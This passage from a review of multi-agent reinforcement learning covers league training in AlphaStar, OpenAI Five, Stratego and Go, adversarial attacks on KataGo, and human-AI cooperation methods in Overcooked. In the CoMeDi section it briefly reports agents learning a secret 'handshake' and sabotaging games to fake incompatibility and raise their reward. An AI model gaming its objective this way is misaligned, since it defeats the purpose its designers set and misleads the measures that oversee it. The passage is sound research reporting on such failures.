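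Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 opponents they had trained outside the league, each with a different strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents did better against these held-out opponents as training went on. Meanwhile, the main exploiters became less successful. The researchers took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

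### Human games as a source of variety

Exploiters can only use strategies they find. Suppose an agent that fights well with ground units tries aircraft. It has spent resources on units it can't yet use, so it loses more often and learns to avoid aircraft. It would have to perform thousands of correct actions by chance to discover a good air strategy. DeepMind describes a vicious circle in which agents abandon strategies that are hard to improve, and these strategies then seem worse than they are.

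AlphaStar used human games in three ways to prevent this. The agents started as imitators of human players. During the rest of their training, they paid a penalty when their choices moved away from those of the imitation network. The main agents also received a description of a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, including the first 20 buildings and units, and sometimes earned extra reward for following it. The ablation added these measures one at a time:

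| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games | 1540 |

Without human games, the agent was worse than StarCraft's very easy built-in bot, which scored 418. Imitation accounts for much of the improvement, but reinforcement learning also needed the penalty that kept agents close to human play. It added 464 points to imitation with the penalty and only 84 without it. The sampled strategies added another 140 points. This is the clearest evidence that variety itself was useful, since those agents already had the human starting point and the penalty.

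Much of the league's variety therefore came from human games, and the exploiters drew on it whenever they were reset to the imitation network. The ablations didn't include a league with exploiters but no human games, so they don't show how much such a league could achieve.

Experience with a smaller league supports the view that exploiters depend on varied starting points. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a reduced version of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but the league had little strategic variety. Training exploiters for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per training period. The researchers therefore trained several imitation networks on different sets of human games, so that exploiters could start from different styles.

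### Later leagues

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They saw the same decline in the exploiters but viewed it less favourably, because they thought the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses as the main agent grew stronger. Their system, ROA-Star, gave most exploiters a specific strategy chosen from 193 human examples. Some exploiters refined strategies with which the main agent already won often, while others practised strategies that it seldom carried out correctly and so had hardly explored.

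Huang and colleagues trained both main agents for ten days with equal computing power, then tested them against every player in the two leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70 per cent of its games on average, but only 1 per cent against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star's agent won 84 per cent on average and 44 per cent against its hardest opponent. The rebuilt AlphaStar had weaknesses that training against its own exploiters had not fixed, so an exploiter's failure to win is poor evidence that an agent has no weaknesses.

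ROA-Star also trained its agents to predict what the opponent was building out of sight and rewarded them for useful scouting. When Huang and colleagues added only this part to their version of AlphaStar, its win rate rose from 22 to 52 per cent against one fixed strategy and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three others. The exploiters were of the same type as before, so the improvement came from recognising opponents sooner and responding to them, not from a change in how the league generated opponents.

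Researchers have applied league training to other games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) uses separate exploiters to test the main agent's attack and defence in simulated football. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) aims to train exploiters with less data, since each new exploiter adds to the training required. *FightLadder* (2024) applies fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training to fighting games, and shows a person beating a trained agent by blocking its attacks and then using low kicks. Work on PSRO has continued in 2026 with *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to generate policies that people can read.

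### Playing the same agent again

Players on Battle.net did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test therefore did not measure how easily a repeat opponent could exploit the agent. In Capture the Flag, two testers needed only a few hours to find a winning plan against the agents on a fixed map, and attackers later found weaknesses even in superhuman Go programs.

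AlphaStar sometimes lost even to people who had not studied it. The computer scientist Dave Churchill told Garisto (2019) that it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. In the published Battle.net recordings, Huang and colleagues found games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with a "cannon rush", an early attack in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons near the opponent's base. This is surprising because Vinyals and colleagues gave the cannon rush as an example of the strategies used by their held-out test opponents. An artificial opponent may not use a strategy as well as a person does, so success against such opponents does not guarantee success against people who play the same way.

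Huang and colleagues tested repeated play by having three professional players each play ROA-Star 20 times on one map, in two sessions a week apart. Between games the players could watch recordings and plan their next attempt, and two of them had chosen to be paid more for a win. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games against them, and the researchers concluded that nobody had found a strategy that beat it consistently. However, ROA-Star had been ahead of all three players at first, so the two who finished level must have won more than half of their later games. Each player also had little more than three hours of play, at about ten minutes a game, which is about half the time that the Capture the Flag testers needed.

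## Go, Dota 2 and Stratego: strong play without a league

AlphaStar's league kept twelve agents learning at once and saved almost 900 players. Several other systems have reached or passed the top human level without a league, by training one agent against itself and sometimes its past versions. So strong play doesn't always require varied opponents. But KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, also learned by self-play, and it loses to opponents that an amateur can beat.

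### Dota 2: one policy in randomised games

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one network control a team's five heroes. In training, OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its games against its newest version and 20 per cent against older ones, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them.

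The system gave each older version i a score q_i and drew it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). A new version started with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current agent beat version i, the score fell by

0.01 / (N × p_i)

where N is the number of saved versions. Dividing by p_i corrects for the fact that the agent meets some versions more often than others. A version that still won kept its score, so the agent gradually stopped meeting opponents it had outgrown. AlphaStar's priority rule had much the same effect.

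Much of the variety in training came from randomising the game. Berner and colleagues varied the heroes on each team, their starting strength and gold, and the items they bought. They also randomised the health of a powerful monster that early agents could not defeat, so that agents sometimes met it in a weakened state and could learn that it was worth attacking. They compare this approach to domain randomisation in robotics. Randomly assigning heroes to parts of the map made little difference in a small ablation. Training was too expensive to test every choice, so it is unclear how much the older opponents contributed.

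In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, 2–0. Both sides chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Berner and colleagues then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether inventive opponents could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those games, it won 99.0 per cent.

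Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. The average team played only 2.3 games, so if the wins had been spread at random, few teams would have won twice. Some of the winners may have been much stronger than the rest, played far more games, or found a tactic that worked repeatedly, but we can't tell which from the totals.

The agent was also far from perfect. Berner and colleagues later used the same method to train a second agent from scratch with about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the version that had defeated the champions.

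### Stratego: regularisation and search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an opposing piece's identity only when it fights one of their own. Good players have to bluff and vary their play, so plain self-play is liable to cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which uses regularisation to prevent this cycling.

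Regularisation means penalising a policy for moving too far from some reference. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the basic rule on which this approach builds. At each step, the new policy π is the one that maximises

E[q(A)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t)

The first term is the expected value of the chosen action A. KL measures how much two policies differ, so the second term pulls the agent towards a reference policy ρ, which typically plays at random, and the third keeps it close to its current policy π_t. The number α sets the strength of the pull, and η sets the size of the step.

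Rock-paper-scissors shows why this works. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and an agent plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. Without regularisation, the best response is to play paper every time, and the cycle begins. With α = 1 and no limit on the step size, the best response is about 33 per cent rock, 37 per cent paper and 30 per cent scissors. The best response to that mixture is even closer to a third each, and repeating the step leads to the equilibrium. But if α is below about 0.58, full steps spiral away from the equilibrium, so the agent has to take smaller ones.

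Ataraxos therefore starts with strong regularisation and large steps, and reduces both during training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly kept the agent weak.

Regularised self-play aims to make the newest version of an agent hard to exploit without mixing in earlier ones, so the system doesn't have to keep old opponents. In fictitious play, only the mixture of past versions is hard to exploit.

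The other component is search during play. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible positions, tries each candidate move in them, and uses its own policy to play both sides for up to 40 moves. It then shifts its policy towards the moves that did well, much as another training step would.

Search raised the agent's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, but the rating fell to 1733 when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the searched policy close to the trained one. They explain that the search, which uses the agent's own policy to simulate the opponent, had overfitted to that policy's quirks. An agent can therefore overfit to a copy of itself while choosing a single move, as well as during training.

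Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw, so he had the time and a reason to look for weaknesses. This made the match a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship. It also used regularised self-play without a league, so regularisation alone can't explain the improvement. Ataraxos searched during play, which DeepNash did not, and learned from about a thirtieth as many games.

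The same techniques produced record scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Every player was a copy of Ataraxos, so those scores are not evidence that it could cooperate with partners it had not trained with.

More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They used plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors and rewarded the agent only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. In a shorter abstract with the same title, Straka and Schmid list population-based self-play among the techniques from earlier work that they dropped.

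### Average skill and exploitability

All these results measure an agent's average skill against typical opponents. This is J(a) in the earlier notation, the average of S(a, p) over some distribution of opponents. Exploitability measures how badly the agent does against the opponent best able to beat it. Rudolph and colleagues define it for two-player zero-sum games as the expected return of a best-responding opponent that plays each side half the time. If it is zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average.

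Suppose there are 1,000 possible opponents. One agent always beats 999 of them and always loses to the last, while another beats each of them 60 per cent of the time. The first has the better average win rate, 99.9 per cent, and is the better choice against an opponent drawn at random. But if the opponent can choose how to play after studying the agent, the first agent always loses and the second still wins 60 per cent of the time. Low exploitability doesn't guarantee a high average either. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often has an exploitability of zero, but wins only as often as they lose against someone who always plays rock.

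Self-play tends to improve an agent's average performance but can leave its worst-case performance almost unchanged. The agent learns from the positions that it and its copies reach. If a type of position almost never comes up, a mistake there barely reduces the agent's reward in training, so training does little to correct it. Ordinary strong opponents don't reveal the mistake either, because sensible play seldom leads to such positions. But an opponent trained against a frozen copy of the agent is rewarded for any mistake it can provoke, and it can steer every game towards that mistake, however rare the position was before.

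Czempin and Gleave found a small example in Simple Push, where one player has to work out which landmark is the target. They could not train a successful attacker against self-play agents until they added a channel through which the players could send each other symbols that had no effect on the game. The attacks succeeded with 50 or more symbols and failed with fewer than 25. The self-play agents had apparently not learned to ignore the channel, although they could safely have done so.

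### KataGo and the ring attack

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search, which looks ahead from the current position. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) froze KataGo and trained adversaries against it. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but couldn't see the network's weights. Each adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

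The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

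| KataGo's search | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits per move | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits per move | 82% |
| 10 million visits per move | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and at 10 million it takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

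KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the adversary did not win by being good at Go. In the layered model that Czarnecki and colleagues use to explain populations, strategies that form a cycle must belong to the same layer, so a superhuman program would share a layer with an amateur. The model may describe the usual styles of strong players well, but that doesn't guarantee it applies to opponents that nobody would normally play against.

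People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Although it loses to amateurs, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

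KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. Twenty games against a world champion therefore can't rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos.

### Three attempts at repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs against such attacks. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the researchers trained a new adversary against the improved program. For the third,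 they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the new program from scratch by self-play.

| Repaired program | Type of attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
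| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

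The first two repairs worked well against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. After nine rounds, for example, it lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries. But new adversaries beat every repaired program, often after training with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program. Most still captured rings, with differences in size, position or the stones inside that hardly matter to a human player. In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking a stone back.

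More search made the attacks less reliable but did not stop them. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

### Would more varied opponents have found the weakness?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since several Go programs share it and a different type of network did not remove it. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way gives an agent little incentive to explore, so a faulty rule for judging rings can persist. On this view, a broader set of opponents might have exposed the fault during training.

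The repairs partly support this view. KataGo quickly learned to beat any fixed attack, and training on many attacks made new ones harder to carry out. At 4,096 visits, the original ring attack won 97 per cent of games against the unrepaired program, while the separately trained adversary won 4 per cent against the program trained over the nine rounds.

However, the nine rounds tested only a narrow set of opponents. Each adversary started from the previous one, and all nine captured rings. The adversary that found the gift attack started from a much earlier stage of training, before it had settled on rings. AlphaStar's exploiters also found new weaknesses by returning to an earlier starting point, so a Go league might do better if its exploiters started from many different points. This could require a lot of computing, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend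 against them.

Adding more opponents may still not be enough. KataGo trained on many kinds of ring and then misjudged slightly different ones, while a person who understands one ring can defend against the others. If training against each new opponent helps with little more than that opponent's variant, the program could need an enormous number of opponents. Tseng and colleagues therefore treat poor generalisation from known attacks and too little diversity in training as two separate problems. They suggest trying PSRO, which adds new opponents automatically, or the regularised training used for DeepNash.

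Training against varied opponents can improve average skill but isn't always necessary. Exploiters raised AlphaStar's rating in its ablation, while the agents for Dota 2, Stratego and Generals.io played well without them. A league might still have improved those three agents, because none of the three projects compared its method with one.

The evidence on low exploitability is mixed. Training with several opponents made agents harder to attack in both of Czempin and Gleave's games, though it had a serious drawback in one of them, Laser Tag. Self-play agents in Laser Tag varied greatly from run to run, and some resisted attack without special training.

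Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability in five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough for a computer to work out the best possible opponent exactly. Across 7,000 training runs, neither PSRO nor a neural version of fictitious play did better than well-tuned regularised self-play, and PSRO usually did much worse. But the researchers tested only the original form of each method and stopped every run after 10 million steps. PSRO trains a new policy for every opponent it adds, so the short runs may have put it at a particular disadvantage.

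## Cooperative cooking: training for human teammates

A Go player benefits from an opponent's mistakes, but in a cooperative game a teammate's mistake loses points for both players, especially if one was relying on the other to do something else. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argued that good results against people in competitive games are therefore little evidence of how well an agent works with them. Even the mixed teams in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag may have won through the agents' individual skill. To test cooperation more directly, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most popular environment for testing coordination.

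### The rules and the five kitchens

To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the object in front of it, for example to pick up an onion. A game usually lasts about a minute.

| Kitchen | Layout | What the players have to coordinate |
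|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room | Staying out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter | Who does which job |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow ring | Walking clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes in one room, pots and serving counter in the other | Handing things over, since neither player can make a soup alone |
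| Counter Circuit | A ring around a long counter | Carrying onions around the ring or, faster, passing them over the counter |

The Coordination Ring is much like the corridor game because either direction works as long as both cooks choose the same one. Overcooked suits this kind of research because standard reinforcement learning can master it, the code is public, and people can learn the rules in minutes and play in a web browser.

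### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. On each set they trained a network to predict a person's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. They built the first network into the simulator as a partner and trained an agent with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. In most kitchens they began with self-play and gradually switched to this network, because otherwise the agent learned to let its partner do the work. They kept the second network, the "human proxy", as a held-out partner for tests.

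The agent trained with a human model was compared with one trained by self-play and with agents from a population of three, trained together using population-based training. The self-play and population agents did very well with their training partners, but with the human proxy they struggled to match a network that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the proxy.

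Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Carroll and colleagues published the average scores only as charts, but the agent's overall lead over each of the other two was statistically significant. They had left out 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

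Many of the self-play agents' failures came from mismatched conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In the Coordination Ring, it kept to its own direction and repeatedly bumped into the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits but the human proxy could not, which may be why the performance gap between agents was smaller with people than with the proxy.

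The human model acted more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it met a wider range of situations. This variety, rather than the model's resemblance to people, may explain the result. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the population agents had the same problems as the self-play agent. But three agents that learn together can easily settle on one convention, so the comparison with population agents was a weak test of whether variety helps.

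### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues tested partner variety with a large population and no human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), starts by training 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random weights. Because the agents never train together, some may learn to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that scores about half as much as the final one, and the final one. This gives 96 partners that differ in both convention and skill, and the weaker ones require no extra training because they are earlier versions of the final agents.

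The researchers then freeze all 96 partners and train a new agent with one of them, drawn at random for each game. The new agent learns a best response to the whole mixture. Its partners no longer learn, so it has to adjust to them. Its network has a memory, so it can in principle work out during a game what its partner is doing.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. They earned ten cents per soup and an average bonus of $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game across all partners. Teams with the FCP agent served significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play with 32 agents, or with a human model. People also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used its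 more frequently used pot only 55.5 per cent of the time, much as people did, while the other agents used one pot far more than the other.

The FCP agent trained with 96 partners, while the agent it was compared with trained with a single human model, built from less data than Carroll and colleagues had used. Because the comparison changed both the number of partners and where they came from, this result does not show that artificial partners are better than human-like ones.

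### Variety of skill or variety of convention?

Strouse and colleagues also trained agents with only the final versions of the 32 partners. In another variant, these final versions had networks of different sizes, and only some had memory. The table shows the average number of soups per game across the five kitchens. These games were almost twice as long as the games with people.

| Test partner | All three versions | Final versions only | Final versions only, varied networks |
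|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled versions cut the score with the human proxy by more than half and significantly lowered the score with real people. All the agents in the table had 32 separately trained partners, so the ablation does not show that conventions were unimportant. A second experiment, which kept all three versions but varied the number of separately trained agents, gives some idea of how much they mattered. With the human proxy, the score rose by about a quarter, from 8.4 soups with four agents to 10.6 with 32, and hardly changed beyond that. Twelve partners of mixed skill from four training runs were therefore much more useful than 32 experts from 32 runs, so variety of skill mattered most in these kitchens.

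Part of the benefit of training with partners of varied skill has little to do with coordination. An FCP agent served 8.6 soups per game with an untrained partner, so it must have done most of the cooking itself. An agent trained only with experts served one soup per game, probably because it relied on its partner's help. Cooking alone, like waiting in the corridor, is a robust policy, and it is useful when a human partner is slow or confused. Weak partners also stand in awkward places, as people often do in this game and experts don't.

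The last two rows of the table are easier tests than the first, because the test partners were produced by nearly the same method as the training partners. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues criticise this practice and point out that human proxies imitate people imperfectly. The tests with real people avoid both problems but are too expensive to repeat for every variant of a method.

### Rewarding unusual actions

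FCP leaves the variety of conventions to chance, so it may need many training runs to find enough of them. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, instead reward the agents in the population for being different. Let π̄(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s, averaged over all members of the population. Each member plays with a copy of itself and receives

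R − α log π̄(a | s)

where R is the normal reward and α sets the size of the bonus. If the population takes an action half the time, the bonus is 0.69α. If it takes the action one time in twenty, the bonus is 3α. Members therefore earn more for actions that the others rarely take. The researchers then train the final agent with beginner, intermediate and best versions of each member, and choose the partners with which it scores worst more often, much as AlphaStar's league did with opponents. They describe the method as domain randomisation applied to partners' policies.

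When paired with a human proxy, this method (MEP) scored higher in all five kitchens with a population of five agents than FCP did with ten. With people, its average score was higher than FCP's and about equal to that of two people playing together. The self-play scores in this comparison came from the study by Carroll and colleagues, not from new participants. The FCP population was also much smaller than the 32 agents that Strouse and colleagues recommend. The result is therefore good evidence that the bonus makes a small population more useful, but not that it makes a large one unnecessary.

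### Penalising compatibility

Two cooks may follow the same strategy, dividing the work in the same way, but take different routes to the pot. A measure based on action probabilities counts them as different, although either could replace the other without loss. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore use the game's reward to measure difference. Two conventions are different if a player following one scores badly with a player following the other.

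An earlier method of this kind, LIPO, trains a whole population at once to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) points out that this can make training unstable. Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, adds one agent at a time and freezes the earlier ones. In the notation used for the corridor, where S(a, p) is the expected return of agent a with partner p, a new agent n maximises

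S(n, n) − α S(n, m) + β M(n, m)

where m is the earlier agent with which n scores best, and α and β are weights. In the corridor, if the first agent keeps right, the first two terms push the second to keep left.

The third term, M, prevents an agent from faking incompatibility with earlier agents. Without M, the agent can learn a "handshake", such as putting a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. If its partner picks up the plate, the partner must be a copy, and the two cook normally. If not, the agent sabotages the game, so it appears incompatible with every earlier agent even if it cooks exactly as they do. CoMeDi therefore starts some games with a random mixture of the two agents' actions and then, without warning, lets the new agent continue with a copy of itself. M is the new agent's expected return from that point on. Because the agent may now be paired with a copy even after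 a failed handshake, sabotaging the game would lower M.

Sarkar and colleagues demonstrated this with two players on a short beam. Without the third term, a player deliberately stepped off the beam in 16 per cent of games with the earlier agent. With β = 0.5, this never happened. With β = 1, the new agent copied the earlier one's moves exactly in 24 per cent of games. Setting β too high therefore reduces the variety the method is meant to create.

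For Overcooked, they generated eight conventions and trained a single agent to do well in self-play while imitating all eight. Twenty-five people then played with this agent and three other agents in the Coordination Ring. The table gives the average number of soups per game.

| Agent | With people | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 5.36 |
| CoMeDi without the third term | 2.48 | 3.06 |
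| Population with different action probabilities | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.47 |

People served slightly more soups with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25. But CoMeDi was also by far the best at cooking when paired with itself, so its lead with people may be partly due to greater skill. 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, the one ordinary self-play had found. The other seven conventions therefore mattered less than their number suggests, although nobody followed a single convention throughout.

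A population of incompatible agents can also leave out important partners. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which partners may head for any of four corners. On LIPO's objective, a population with one agent for each corner scores 36 − 48α. A population with two agents for each of two corners scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. LIPO therefore selects the population that leaves out two corners, and an agent trained with it will not be prepared for partners who go there.

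### Generating new partners

All these populations are finite, but people can play in endless variations. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore train a generative model that can produce a new partner for every game. Their method, GAMMA, starts with recorded games, either from people or from an existing population. One network compresses a player's game into 16 numbers that represent the player's style. A second network uses these numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. To create a partner, the researchers draw 16 random numbers and let the second network play using them. Some of these partners fall between the recorded styles and others combine them. The agent still maximises J(a), its average score over a distribution of partners, but the distribution is now continuous.

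If a few human games are available, the researchers can also adjust the second network to them and draw the numbers from the region where those games lie, so that the agent spends more of its training with partners that resemble people.

Eighty people tested nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder version, Multi-Strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. The table gives average points per one-minute game. "Direct" agents trained with the original partners, and "generated" agents trained with partners produced by a model of the original ones.

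| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-Strategy, direct | Multi-Strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

Generated partners improved the results for every artificial population, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. The original data still limited what the model could produce. CoMeDi's agents never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the agent trained with partners generated from them. Liang and colleagues explain that CoMeDi tends not to include both onion-soup and tomato-soup cooks in its population, because a pair making different soups can leave the game in a state from which they can't recover.

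The results in the table also reverse one of the FCP study's findings. The agent trained with a simple model of human play beat the FCP agent in both kitchens, and in Multi-Strategy Counter it was not significantly worse than the best agent in the study. Liang and colleagues trained only eight agents for their FCP population. But in Strouse and colleagues' own tests, FCP scored only 14 per cent lower with eight agents than with 32, so population size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. They had warned that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population. In the kitchen with two recipes, a few dozen human games were more useful than any of the artificial populations that Liang and colleagues used directly.

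### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so the agent keeps practising with many that it already handles well. AlphaStar's exploiters avoided this waste by looking for the main agents' weaknesses. A teammate trained to do the same would learn to sabotage the game, because that is the easiest way to lower the agent's score. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, a method that prevents this sabotage. GOAT first trains a generative model on games played by MEP agents and freezes it. An adversary then chooses the 16 numbers that define a partner but can't change how the model turns them into actions, so it can only select partners that the model has learned to produce from cooperative games.

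The adversary looks for the partner p with the highest regret, defined as

S(p, p) − S(a, p)

A partner's regret is how much better it scores with a copy of itself than with the agent. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy, so its regret can't be above zero. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. The adversary therefore tends to select competent partners that the agent has not yet learned to work with. MEP favours partners with whom the agent scores low, whether or not they are competent, so it can use training time on partners with whom no agent could do well. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimised the agent's score. It settled on a group of unhelpful partners, some of which stood still in a corner, and the resulting agent did worse with a human proxy.

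Like GOAT, CoMeDi rewards a partner for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with others. But CoMeDi trains new partners to widen this gap, which is how handshakes arise, while GOAT only searches among existing partners.

In a test with 40 people, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher in Multi-Strategy Counter than the best earlier method tested. In Counter Circuit it was not significantly better than MEP or GAMMA. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to all three being close to the best possible score. That explanation seems doubtful, because in Liang and colleagues' study the version of GAMMA that used human games scored clearly higher than MEP in the same kitchen. The GOAT study did not include that version, so it is unclear whether searching for difficult partners works better than adding a few human games.

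Most of these populations consist of partners trained to serve as many soups as possible, or partly trained versions of them. People may also care about how they make the soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The FCP agent added onions to the same pots anyway, which produced mixed soups that nobody had ordered and that earned no points. The paper proposes giving the training partners hidden preferences, so that the agent has to work out what a partner wants to cook from its behaviour.

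## Four games compared: when a larger population helped

The original Capture the Flag agents trained with varied maps and varied partners at once, and each cooking study covered only one game. McKee and colleagues instead varied the number of maps and the number of partners separately, in four games on small grids. All their agents used the same network design and learning rule, so differences between the games are easier to interpret than differences between studies.

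| Game | Players | Players' interests | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
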